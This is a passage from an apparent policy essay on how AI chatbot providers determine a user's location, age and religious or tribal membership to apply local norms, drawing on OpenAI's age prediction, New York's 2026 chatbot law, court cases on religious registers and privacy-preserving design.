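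Telling the model to ignore such clues may not be enough, because a supplied location appeared in unrelated replies in the tests by Col and Chan. A provider should therefore test the system's behavior. It can ask the same question about a deposit many times, always with "Ohio" as the declared state, while varying the dialect and adding stray references to other places. If the deadline in the answer changes, the system is acting on inferences. Outside auditors can run this test too, since they need only the answers.

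The provider can also promise not to store an inferred location, which keeps the guess from being used in later conversations or shared with other companies. But the messages it was inferred from remain, and a thief or a government that obtains them can repeat the inference with its own model. For someone who writes a lot, deleting old conversations may protect her location better than storing it less precisely.

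Finally, the provider can promise to use the fact a user declares even when the user's writing suggests a different one. The declaration is better evidence when, for example, the student from Ohio who rents in Michigan writes constantly about Ohio but still needs Michigan's deadline, or when another user is asking on behalf of a sister in Texas.

This promise matters most to someone like the user in Dubai who says she is in Canada. Even if a VPN hides her IP address, local details in her messages could reveal where she is. If the provider compared her claim with her writing, it could find out that the claim is false without asking her for anything, and she might never learn how.

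The law sometimes prevents a provider from making this promise about age. Under California's act on age signals, for example, a chatbot provider might have to disregard a user's declared adult age if the user writes about starting seventh grade.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI already uses inference on a large scale to decide which ChatGPT users are under 18. Biometric Update calls the method age inference, while OpenAI calls it age prediction. The company began introducing it in January 2026, and since August the predictions have helped determine who gets ChatGPT for Teens. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version must not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence.

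OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals used to predict a user's age, including how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use the account over time, and the age they stated. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. When OpenAI lacks information or confidence about a user's age, it applies its protections for teenagers.

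If a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI emails her and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. Her account stays active, and she can see her age category in the settings. To change it, she verifies her age with Persona, an identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI doesn't receive them.

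When another company checks a user's age, OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, which is more than the "over" or "under" that the European Data Protection Board suggested for age checks. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. A user who dislikes being profiled can therefore end the predictions by showing the other company her face or passport, if the check is available for her account. She can also object by email.

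### Errors in both directions

OpenAI gave no error rates when it announced the system. The best-known figure is from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and the system may have improved since.

When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT between July and September, accounts registered to adults never moved into the teen version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active, according to the Associated Press report *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That objection concerns alerts to parents, another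 part of the test, and doesn't explain why the adult accounts never moved. The Associated Press also reported that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI.

A test account may not resemble a real child's account in its hours or habits, so the result can't provide an error rate. People also joke and play roles, which is a reason not to move an account over one sentence. But a repeated statement that the user is 13 is much better evidence than the time of day she logs in. A system that analyzes her habits but ignores what she says about herself intrudes on her privacy without giving her much protection.

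Age detection can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had ended up with the teen restrictions, but it isn't clear how many.

The missing figure matters because most users are adults. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, and Common Sense Media says OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so roughly one in ten may be a minor. Suppose the system misses 12% of minors and, for illustration, wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 88 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults, so about a third of the people it flagged would be adults.

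### When inference is worth its cost

Inference spares most adults from having to show documents. With the same numbers, if OpenAI demanded identity documents from everyone who wanted the adult version, all 900 adults would have to provide them. With age prediction, only 45 would have a reason to, and they could keep using the teen version instead. This most benefits adults who have no identity document or who fear a leak like Discord's.

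In return, the system analyzes the habits of all 1,000 users, most of whom will never notice. Those it misjudges can't easily contest the result. OpenAI gives examples of its signals, but a user who receives the email doesn't learn which ones led the system to move her account. She therefore can't show, for instance, that it misread her late-night questions about homework, and can only provide stronger evidence about herself.

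This exchange may be reasonable for age, where the main alternative is to check everyone. It is much harder to justify for most norms that depend on location. A tenant, for example, has no reason to lie about which state she lives in, so the provider can ask her.

Location errors would also be more common for people who have moved. Location and place of birth are separate attributes in Staab and colleagues' data, but clues to one can look like clues to the other. A nurse from Lagos who now lives in Ohio may still write Nigerian English and talk about Nigerian food and football. A system that relied on these clues could give her Nigerian tenancy rules, while a neighbor who grew up in Ohio would get the right ones. Newcomers are also less likely to notice the mistake, because they don't yet know the local rules. A guess based on dialect can also amount to a guess about ethnic origin, which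 EU law protects more strictly than location.

If a provider infers a user's location anyway, it should at least show her the result. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) demonstrates one way to do this. Participants uploaded their chatbot histories, and a model turned them into statements about each person, with a level of confidence for each statement. Earlier software had produced such statements as background for AI assistants, but the study's tool showed them to the people they described. A chatbot could similarly show "Probably lives in Ohio" in its settings, with buttons to correct or delete it. Once the user confirms the guess, the provider can rely on her confirmation instead of the inference.

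## Establishing community membership

A provider can estimate a user's state from an IP address, but it has no comparable way to look up whether someone is Muslim or belongs to a Native American tribe. Communities also disagree about who belongs to them, so a user's membership may not be a settled fact. When it is, it is often special category data, and leaking it could do far more harm than leaking the user's state.

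A chatbot can usually avoid establishing whether a user belongs to a community, because the user can state the norm she wants applied. For example, a user who wants recipes without pork or wine can write "apply halal rules to recipes" instead of "I am Muslim".

### Who decides who belongs

Whether someone belongs to a community can depend on whether membership is judged by descent, practice, recognition by the community or the person's own word. Orthodox rabbis count the child of a Jewish mother as Jewish. The American Reform movement also accepts the child of a Jewish father if the child grows up with a Jewish identity. Oswald Rufeisen, born to Jewish parents in Poland, became a Catholic monk and later applied to immigrate to Israel as a Jew. In 1962 Israel's Supreme Court refused to treat him as a Jew, although he was still Jewish under traditional rabbinic law.

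Shachar (2000), in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, discusses a similar dispute in the United States. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, and had married a man from outside it. The tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders as members, but not the children of women who did. Martinez challenged the rule, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court left the decision to the tribe. Canada instead changed its Indian Act in 1985 to restore status to women who had lost it by marrying outsiders. Shachar doubts that imposing such a rule from outside is necessarily the best solution.

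If Martinez's daughter told a chatbot that she belonged to the pueblo, it would have to side with her or with the tribe, and it would have no neutral way to choose.

### Where religion decides family law

In some states, a person's religion determines which law governs their marriage and divorce, so the state has to decide who belongs to each religious community. Shachar compares these family laws to citizenship laws, since communities use them to mark who is a member.

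| Country | How the state establishes religion | What can happen to converts and dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | A population register, and separate inquiries by religious courts | The state may accept a conversion that the rabbinical courts reject |
| Lebanon | A civil register, which normally puts children in their father's community | They can change or remove the entry, but the country has no general law on civil marriage |
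| India | Courts examine birth, upbringing and conduct when there is a dispute | Conversion gives a Hindu's spouse a ground for divorce but doesn't end the marriage |

In Israel, a person can count as Jewish for immigration but not for marriage. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people who convert in Israel through the Reform or Conservative movements are Jews under the immigration law. The Orthodox rabbinate, which controls Jewish marriage, still doesn't recognize these conversions, so a convert may have to marry abroad.

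The record can also leave people without a court. Shachar describes a girl born in Israel to an unmarried Muslim mother, who asked the Muslim religious court to order the alleged father to pay child support. The court said it couldn't do so under Muslim law because the parents had never married, and suggested a civil court. The civil court replied that only the religious court could decide who a Muslim child's father was. The Supreme Court eventually left legal fatherhood to the religious court but allowed the civil court to order support from the biological father, since Israel's secular law requires parents to support their children whatever their religion.

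Lebanon recognizes 18 religious communities and applies 15 separate family laws to them. Some Sunni fathers who have only daughters have registered as Shia, because under Sunni inheritance law part of the estate would go to more distant male relatives. Their entry in the register determines which law applies, even if their beliefs haven't changed. If only one spouse converts, the law under which the couple married still governs the marriage. Since 2009 people have also been able to ask to have their religion removed from the register. In 2013 a couple who had done so persuaded the government to register their civil marriage, but later officials refused to register others.

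In *Sarla Mudgal* (1995), India's Supreme Court considered Hindu husbands who had converted to Islam in order to take a second wife. It held that their first marriages continued under Hindu law, so the second marriages were void. Couples who want to avoid religious law can marry under the Special Marriage Act, but the act provides for a public notice 30 days before the wedding, which can expose interfaith couples who are hiding the marriage from their families.

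Suppose a woman in Beirut asks a chatbot how to get a divorce. The chatbot can ask which authority performed her marriage, since that usually determines which law applies, and it doesn't need to know what she believes. Her answer still suggests a religion, but she doesn't have to profess one. It is also a more accurate guide to the law than her beliefs would be if she has lost her faith or doesn't share her husband's.

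### Rwanda's identity cards

A government can use a record of membership for purposes that its creators never intended. Around 1930, Belgian officials in Rwanda began issuing identity booklets that classified people as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. In a history of the booklets, *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace*, Piton (2019) argues that race was one entry among many in a system for identifying and registering the population, and that recording it wasn't the main purpose. The 1944 version called the category "race".

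Rwanda kept the entry after independence and used it to enforce discrimination. KT Press' *The Passport to Death Story of Rwanda's Notorious ID* (2015) describes a quota system that entitled Hutu to 90% of places in education and employment, and Tutsi to 10%. Piton reports the testimony of Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi who lost his papers in the early 1990s. A clerk who played football with him wrote "Hutu" on the replacement card and said it would be useful one day. The mayor, Octavien Ngenzi, fined the clerk 500 francs and issued a card marked "Tutsi".

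In 1994 extremists in Rwanda killed between 800,000 and a million people in about three months, most of them Tutsi. They checked identity cards at roadblocks to decide whom to kill. Chantal Mukamana told KT Press that she chewed up her card when she reached a roadblock so that the killers couldn't read her ethnic group. A French court later sentenced Octavien Ngenzi, a former mayor, to life in prison for his part in the genocide. At Ngenzi's appeal in 2018, a survivor whose wife and two daughters had died in a massacre showed the court his old card, which Ngenzi had signed.

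Officials had long suspected Tutsi of obtaining false identity cards, and during the genocide, besides checking cards, the killers judged people by their appearance or asked their neighbors. Piton recounts the case of Claudette, whose family had Hutu cards. Local people sent a delegation to her father's home region and learned that her grandfather had once been known as a Tutsi. The killers then murdered her father and grandfather.

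The genocide therefore might well have happened without identity cards, and the cards alone would not have caused it. But the cards let people at roadblocks classify any stranger who came past, whereas neighbors could identify only the people nearby. Someone who controls a database can go further and list every member of a group without meeting any of them.

Rwanda also shows the danger of waiting to delete such a record. Before the genocide, President Juvénal Habyarimana announced that the government would remove ethnicity from identity cards, and the extremist press attacked the idea. His government never did it, and the entry stayed on the cards until after the genocide.

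A religion field in a chatbot's settings is much less dangerous than the ethnicity entry on Rwandan identity cards, which militias checked at roadblocks in 1994 to decide whom to kill. Most leaks of religious data would cause embarrassment, discrimination or no harm at all. But the provider can't know which government will demand its records in ten years, and for a few users the harm could be irreversible. A small chance of such harm can outweigh the convenience of storing users' religion.

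### Religion on Turkish identity cards

Courts have also limited when a state may make people reveal their religion. In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Turkish identity card that listed its holder's religion as "Islam". Işık was an Alevi. Some Alevi scholars regard their faith as a separate religion, and others regard it as the original form of Islam. Işık asked a court in İzmir to change the entry to "Alevi".

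The İzmir court consulted the state's Directorate of Religious Affairs, which said that the Alevi faith was an interpretation of Islam. It then refused Işık's request, because the cards showed religions but not their branches. Işık objected that a federation of Alevi associations would have given a different opinion.

The European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to one, that Turkey had violated Işık's freedom of religion. That freedom includes a right not to disclose one's beliefs, and Işık had to show his identity card to public authorities and private businesses in everyday life. The Court also held that a neutral state may not assess whether religious beliefs are legitimate, so the Turkish authorities should not have ruled on what his faith was.

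By then, Turkey had changed the law to let people leave the religion box on their identity cards blank. The Court said this didn't solve the problem, because a blank box would make the cardholder stand out. One judge dissented because a person could ask for a blank box without saying what they believed, though he too saw no reason for an identity card to mention religion.

The judgment doesn't directly bind a private AI provider, because the European Convention on Human Rights applies to states. It matters more if a state orders the provider to collect data on users' religion, since users could then challenge the order.

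The Court's reasoning about blank boxes also depends on how many people fill them in. If 98% of cards name a religion, a blank one reveals 5.6 bits of identifying information. If only 2% of chatbot users fill in an optional religion field, a blank field reveals 0.03 bits, and the users who fill it in stand out. An optional field in a chatbot is therefore less of a problem for people who ignore it than Turkey's box was, but it still collects more information than most requests need.

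### The declaration for Greek schools

Even a statement of what someone doesn't believe can reveal too much. *Papageorgiou and Others v. Greece* (2019) concerned families on the small islands of Milos and Sifnos, whose daughters had to attend religious education classes. Greece exempted pupils who weren't Orthodox Christians, but both parents had to sign a solemn declaration to that effect, and a teacher had to countersign it.

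The head of the school then had to check the declaration. The Court took this to mean comparing it with the child's birth certificate, which listed the parents' religion. If the two conflicted, the head had to alert a prosecutor. The penalty for a false declaration was at least three months in prison.

The Greek government argued that parents didn't have to name their religion and that, without the declaration, pupils might claim the exemption to have fewer exams. Greece's data protection authority had accepted the procedure in 2015 because the form asked for no religious justification. The European Court nevertheless ruled for the families, holding that the declaration forced them to act in a way that let others infer their beliefs. The risk of stigma was also greater on a small island than in a city. In the 2017–18 school year, only 876 primary pupils in Greece used the exemption, and Sifnos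 had one primary school.

A less intrusive procedure was available. According to the Greek Helsinki Monitor, a human rights group that took part in the case, the ministry had confirmed in 2008 that families could request an exemption for reasons of conscience without declaring their beliefs. In September 2015 a minister proposed letting parents simply ask for their child not to attend, but withdrew the idea after the Archbishop objected.

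The Court didn't rule on that simpler request, and classmates would still notice who left the room. The judgment also doesn't prevent a private chatbot from offering religious settings. But it is a good reason not to design one that compares what users say about their faith with other records, or that asks them to confirm they are "not Muslim" before it suggests a wine, when it could just ask whether they want wine.

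### Data that reveal a religion indirectly

EU data protection law binds private companies directly, and under it a halal setting can count as information about religion. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce sexual orientation from that name.

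The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special category data. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" some protected facts and data "concerning" others. The Court read both words to include deductions, because limiting deductions to the first would undermine the law's aim of giving sensitive facts stronger protection. It also thought publishing the partner's name probably went further than necessary, since the website could have said "spouse" or "partner" and listed the relevant interests.

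The case concerned publication to anyone with an internet connection, so it doesn't settle how the law treats a setting that only the provider can read. But the Court's reasoning about deduction isn't limited to publication. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that a private online pharmacy's customer orders were health data, even though the customers might have been buying for someone else. The same argument could apply to a user who saves a halal setting for a guest.

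The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, concludes that companies need a legal basis under both Article 6 and Article 9 of the GDPR to process special category data. For a chatbot, the safest basis is the user's explicit consent, which the provider can request when she saves the setting.

This reading of the law is hard to limit, because a surname or a regular restaurant order can also suggest a religion. Asking for consent every time would be impractical. A saved setting labeled "halal" or "kosher" is a much clearer case, because the provider created the category and knows what it suggests.

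### Stating the norm instead of the membership

A user who chooses a norm in the settings does not reveal whether she belongs to the community, how observant she is or why she wants the rule. A nurse planning hospital meals and a man cooking for his Muslim in-laws may both ask for halal recipes. Membership is easier to infer when few people outside the community want the same rule.

| Membership | Norm the user could state instead | Who else might state it |
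|---|---|---|
| "I am Muslim" | "Apply halal rules to recipes" | Caterers, hosts, relatives |
| "I am Jewish" | "Schedule nothing from Friday evening to Saturday evening" | Seventh-day Adventists, people with weekend jobs |
| "I am a Latter-day Saint" | "Suggest no alcohol, coffee or tea" | People avoiding both alcohol and caffeine |
| "I am a Jain" | "No meat, eggs, onions or potatoes" | Very few people |

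Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are Muslim. If 40 of them save a halal setting, and 20 of the other 9,900 users do so because they cook for someone else, then 40 of the 60 people with the setting are Muslim, and anyone who sees it on an account can raise their estimate that the user is Muslim from 1% to 67%. If the setting is "no pork" instead, and 50 Muslims and 300 others save it, only one in seven people with the setting is Muslim.

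The numbers are invented, but they show why a user who needs privacy should state the narrowest rule that will do. However, "no pork" doesn't exclude wine or non-halal beef, so an observant Muslim may need the broader setting. She can also include the rule in a single request without saving it.

How much a setting reveals about a user also depends on the country. In Egypt, where most people are Muslim, a halal setting reveals very little, while a request for pork recipes may reveal that the user is a Christian or a foreigner. If the provider turns on halal rules for everyone there by default, the few people who turn them off stand out, as do holders of Turkish identity cards with the religion field left blank.

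A chatbot can give better answers when users state the norm they follow than when they name their religion. Many Jews of Central and Eastern European descent avoid rice and beans at Passover, while many Jews of Middle Eastern descent eat them. Scholars of the Hanafi school of Islamic law traditionally forbid most shellfish, which other Sunni schools allow. If an Alevi user asks for reminders about the fast he keeps, a chatbot can provide them without deciding whether he is a Muslim.

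For most such requests the user's word is enough, because someone who falsely asks for a halal recipe gains nothing except a halal recipe.

### When outsiders adopt a community's norms

A community may object that its rules belong to a shared way of life and that a settings menu turns them into a consumer preference. Shachar argues that no community can survive unless it can define its own membership. If millions of people learn what "kosher" means from a chatbot's simplified definition, that definition may also begin to displace the community's own.

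Checking membership wouldn't address the reasonable worry about dilution, because a chatbot can oversimplify Jewish law for Jews as easily as for anyone else. It would help more to say whose interpretation the system is using, mention important disagreements and refer difficult questions to a rabbi or another authority the user accepts. Communities also often want outsiders to follow their rules, for example when a Christian host cooks for Jewish guests. Using the setting doesn't make the host Jewish or give him a say in the community.

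The objection is much stronger when a norm restricts who may know something. Some Aboriginal communities in Australia reserve certain stories and images for initiated men or for women. A user who writes "apply the rules for initiated men" would get access to the material by stating the norm, which is what the community wants to prevent. A general chatbot has no good way to check whether the user belongs to the permitted group and should leave the material out. The community can share it in person or through a system it controls.

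### Leaving a norm without announcing it

Some members need protection from their own community's rules. A state may give a minority group authority over its members in order to treat the group fairly, but this can expose some members to unfair treatment within the group. Shachar calls this the "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". She is concerned with burdens that fall systematically on one category of people, especially women in family law. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions*, she argues that such arrangements can force these members to choose between their culture and their rights.

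A chatbot can make this problem worse through the information it provides, though it can't create the problem as a state can, because it has no power to marry or divorce anyone. Suppose a woman has saved "I am an Orthodox Jew" and asks how to leave her husband. Under Orthodox law she needs him to grant a religious divorce, and some husbands refuse. A system that answered only from religious law might not tell her that a civil court could divide their property or protect her from violence.

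If a user has saved only "keep recipes kosher", the system doesn't assume that she wants religious law applied to her question about divorce. She can ask about civil law, religious law or both. She can also stop following one rule and keep the others, without declaring that she has left the community. This fits Shachar's view that people have several identities at once and that law shouldn't reduce them to one.

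Norm settings can still expose her. If her husband uses the same account, he may notice that she has turned off the kosher setting. The provider can reduce this risk by letting her override a setting for one conversation without changing the saved setting, and by not notifying anyone else. A relative may also have chosen the setting for her. A religious setting shouldn't remove information about her legal rights or how to get help, whoever chose it.

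Some communities will object that this makes their norms too easy to abandon, and that their norms survive partly because members who leave face social penalties. They are free to persuade members to stay, but a provider has no duty to help enforce those penalties, and a membership record would help a family or religious authority do so. Shachar would keep group authority but divide it between the group and the state, and the Israeli child support case shows how such a division can work. A chatbot can do something similar by applying the user's religious rules where she asks for them and always including the state's law when her rights are at stake.

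### Norms that bind only actual members

Some rules depend on membership in a community, so it isn't enough for a user to state the rule. Several tribes in Washington State have treaty rights to fish that other residents don't have. Asking a chatbot to apply tribal fishing rules doesn't give a user those rights.

The system can answer a question about fishing without knowing whether the user belongs to a tribe, by saying that members may fish under their tribe's rules and that other people generally need a state license. The user knows which group she is in, and an officer on the river can check her tribal identification card. The same approach works for most questions about religious marriage or tribal benefits, because a court, a member of the clergy or a tribal office will establish membership later if it matters.

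The chatbot needs to know a user's tribal membership only when it acts for her, such as by filling in an application that asks for her tribe. It can then enter her answer and leave the checking to the office that receives the form. If the provider itself has to verify her membership, the tribe could issue a yes/no proof, since it keeps the membership roll and has the best claim to decide who is on it. But the tribe's signature on the proof would reveal which tribe she belongs to, just as a Maltese credential reveals its country. For a tribe with 3,000 members, that is nearly 17 bits of identifying information about an American user.

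## Handling refusal, conflicting evidence and stored data

Whichever source a provider chooses, some users won't supply the fact it needs. They may distrust the provider, lack a suitable document, or get a more convenient rule by staying silent. Others will supply a fact that contradicts what the provider already knows. Every answer also leaves the provider with data it must keep or delete.

### What to do when the fact is missing

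A *default* is the rule a system applies when it doesn't know the relevant fact about a user. Under a *strict default*, the system applies a protective rule to everyone until they show that they aren't covered. Under a *permissive default*, it applies the rule only to people it knows are covered. Under a *common baseline*, it gives everyone the same protection, so it doesn't need the fact.

| Default | Who bears the error | Who has a reason to supply evidence |
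|---|---|---|
| Strict | People outside the rule who can't or won't prove it | People outside the rule |
| Permissive | People the rule should protect, if they stay silent | People who want the protection |
| Common baseline | Everyone who gets a protection they don't need, and anyone who needs more | Nobody |

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and asks everyone to prove they are adults. The check is always accurate, but 270 of the 900 adults ignore it. A strict default, which treats unverified users as minors, gives the minors' version to those 270 adults as well as to all 100 minors. A permissive default gives every adult the adult version, but it also gives that version to all 100 minors if none of them admits to being a minor.

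The better choice depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the chance that an unverified user is covered by the rule, M the harm of missing a protection, and U the harm of receiving one unnecessarily. The strict default does less harm when pM > (1 − p)U, which is the same as

p > U / (U + M)

In the example, 100 of the 370 unverified users are minors, so p is 27%. The strict default is better if a minor missing the protection is more than 2.7 times as harmful as an adult receiving it unnecessarily. Sending sexual content to a 13-year-old easily meets that test, but failing to show a reminder may not.

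A common baseline works best when the protection barely burdens people who don't need it. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, described New York's earlier law on companion chatbots, which takes this approach. Operators must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis center, and remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Neither duty depends on age, so users get both protections without disclosing theirs.

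### New York's chatbot law

New York has added a strict default for other features. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features". An operator may not provide any of them to a user in the state unless it has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't a minor. An adult who ignores the check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

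The law covers generative AI systems that hold ongoing conversations in natural language, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and chatbots that are only for customer service, research or technical assistance and can't respond on other topics.

The restrictions cover much more than romance. A restricted chatbot can't flatter the user, present opinions as its own or imply that it has a professional relationship with her. It also can't use what she said about her health in an earlier session. Read literally, that last rule means that if an unverified adult mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a cookie recipe on Tuesday, the chatbot must ignore the allergy unless she mentions it again.

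Until the state attorney general's rules on age checks apply, the statute sets its own conditions:

- The operator must offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator.
- The operator may rely on a user's own statement of age only if she says she is a minor.
- The method must reasonably guard against evasion and keep as little information as is reasonable.

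LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one method must not rely on government identification. The statute is slightly looser, because an operator could instead offer a check that uses an official document but hides the user's identity, such as a yes/no proof from a digital driver's license. Such a check would protect privacy but exclude people without an identity document.

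These conditions may last less than a month. The law also accepts the methods allowed under New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. That act's rules take effect on 25 January 2027. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), platforms must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification for both the age check and an appeal.

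The SAFE rules also limit how often a certified method may mistake a minor for an adult. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) puts the limit at 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds. A lawsuit may delay the rules. *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law* (Mathur-Ashton, 24 November 2026) reports that NetChoice, the trade group that challenged Mississippi's law, has sued.

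The chatbot law applies only when the user is physically in New York, so the New York teenager at summer camp in Vermont loses its protection. The law sets conditions for checking age but none for checking location.

### Who bears the error in New York

New York's default mostly burdens adults who don't complete the check, but it also burdens minors who pass as adults. Under the statute, a user is a "covered minor" only if the operator has actual knowledge that she is a minor. An operator that used a permitted method therefore doesn't seem to break the law when a 17-year-old gets through, although an operator that skips the check risks a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

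The industry group Tech:NYC argues that protecting children shouldn't cut them off from learning tools, according to AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). The law restricts features rather than access, so a minor can still ask a chatbot about algebra. The objection still has some merit, because a chatbot that acts as a tutor might imply a professional relationship or an authority role. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. A cautious operator may therefore remove more features than the law requires, and adults who haven't verified their age would lose them too.

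Under the SAFE rules, an adult who is content with the restricted version doesn't have to prove their age, so NetChoice overstates the problem when it objects that screening out minors creates a privacy risk for every user. EPIC (2025) recommended that platforms turn the restricted features off for everyone and ask for age only when a user wants to turn them on.

A chatbot operator could do the same, or leave the features out and check nobody. But it has less freedom to do so than a feed operator, because many adults can do without a personalized feed, while a chatbot that can't remember an allergy is a noticeably worse assistant. A strict default on a feature is still much milder than blocking the whole service, as Bluesky did in Mississippi.

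Whatever the default, the provider should record a user who refuses an age check as "unverified" rather than "minor". A refusal is weak evidence of age, and a false label could carry over to other products the adult uses.

### When a declaration and a lookup disagree

A user says she lives in Ohio, and an IP lookup places her in Michigan. Both can be right if she is traveling, so the provider should first determine which fact the rule depends on. New York's chatbot law depends on where she is, so the lookup is more relevant. California's law on addictive feeds depends on where she resides, so her statement matters more. Her deposit deadline depends only on where the apartment is.

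The two sources sometimes conflict, for example when a user says she is currently in state A and the lookup returns state B. Suppose she must be in one of the two, each is equally likely beforehand, and the sources make errors independently. The lookup is right 95% of the time and declarations 90%.

The probability that her declaration is right and the lookup is wrong, which would put her in A, is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The probability of the reverse, which would put her in B, is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The chance that she is in B is therefore 0.095 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 68%. If declarations are right 98% of the time, the same calculation gives a 72% chance that she is in A.

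In general, if d is the accuracy of declarations and l the accuracy of the lookup, the odds of A against B are

(prior odds of A against B) × d/(1 − d) × (1 − l)/l

If two conflicting answers were equally likely beforehand, the one from the more accurate source is more likely to be correct. The last two rows below use MaxMind's estimate that its database identifies the correct US state about 80% of the time.

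| Declarations right | Lookup right | Chance that the user is in the state she declared |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 32% |
| 98% | 95% | 72% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% |
| 98% | 80% | 92% |

At that accuracy, the provider should believe the user even if one declaration in ten is false. It would have grounds to overrule her only if the lookup were more accurate or the rule gave people a strong reason to lie.

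The states' relative populations also affect the odds. New York has about 5.6 times as many people as Connecticut. If the lookup is right 95% of the time and declarations are right 90% of the time, a user who declares New York while the lookup returns Connecticut has a 73% chance of being in New York. A user who declares Connecticut while the lookup returns New York has an 8% chance of being in Connecticut. A system that always picks the likelier state will therefore overrule truthful people from small states more often than those from large ones.

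Errors may also not be independent. If a carrier sends its New York customers through a gateway in Connecticut, ten lookups will repeat the same mistake, so the provider should count them as a single piece of evidence.

The choice of rule should depend on how harmful each mistake would be, as well as on which state is more likely. Suppose a protection exists only in B, and missing it is nine times as harmful as receiving it unnecessarily. By the formula for defaults, the provider should apply the protection whenever the chance of B exceeds 10%, even if A is 72% likely. For the deposit question, the provider can give both deadlines instead of choosing one. Either way, it should show the user which state's rule it is using and let her correct it.

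Evidence about a user's age can change after an age check. Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* describes the proposed version of the SAFE rules, which gave a platform 10 business days to change a user's status to minor once it had actual knowledge of her age. If a user verified as an adult seriously says she is 15, a chatbot can act faster by restricting the conversation at once and offering a new check.

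The provider shouldn't keep a list of conflicts between users' stated locations and other evidence of where they are. Such a list would identify people who travel, use VPNs or hide their location, including the user in Dubai who says she is in Canada.

### Keeping the answer and deleting the evidence

Once a provider knows which rule applies, it seldom needs the evidence again. It can store the rule group and delete the coordinates, documents or messages that established it, much as the EU's Portability Regulation requires of streaming services. A useful record might contain only "hourly reminders", the kind of source, the date and an expiry date. The provider will still receive IP addresses, which it may need briefly for security and can then delete.

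The expiry date depends on how quickly the fact goes out of date. Presence can change within hours, so it should expire at the end of the session. Residence changes more slowly, with roughly 2.5% of Americans moving to another state each year. If declarations of residence are 98% accurate when users make them, moves will add another two percentage points of error after about ten months, which is a reasonable time to ask again.

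Data collected for a rule can also be useful for advertising. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle US government allegations that it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target ads. Under New York's chatbot law, an operator may use information it collects for an age check only to determine age, and must delete it immediately after the attempt, even if the check fails. The only exception is information it needs to comply with state or federal law.

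A provider should apply the same limit to location, which the New York provision doesn't cover. If a user names Michigan to get a deposit deadline, the provider shouldn't use that to show her ads from Michigan law firms.

### Facts that move through an assistant's memory

A ban on advertising doesn't stop a chatbot from carrying a fact into the wrong conversation. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call one form of this *compositional privacy harm*. It occurs when three conditions hold:

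1. Each step is lawful on its own.
2. Each step is necessary for the harm, so removing any one would have prevented it.
3. The whole chain breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information, and this has a real effect on that person.

Their example is a cancer survivor whose national law lets her withhold the old diagnosis from insurers. She turns on a chatbot's memory and tells it she fears the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but include regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. She submits them, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk.

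The chatbot company and the insurer never exchange data, and someone reviewing either system might find nothing wrong. Data protection law limits a company to its stated purpose, but KC and colleagues point out that a purpose as broad as "personalised assistance" covers both conversations. One could reply that such a broad purpose is already unlawful, or that the survivor should have read the draft more carefully. KC and colleagues accept that a court might fault one of the steps, but argue that it would have to reconstruct the whole chain to see the problem. Their argument is legal and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

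Facts stored to apply local and community norms can be revealed when a chatbot uses them for another task. A user might save a halal setting for recipes and later ask for help with a job application. If the chatbot adds to the application that she would like Friday afternoons free, the employer could learn something about her religion that she had shared only for cooking.

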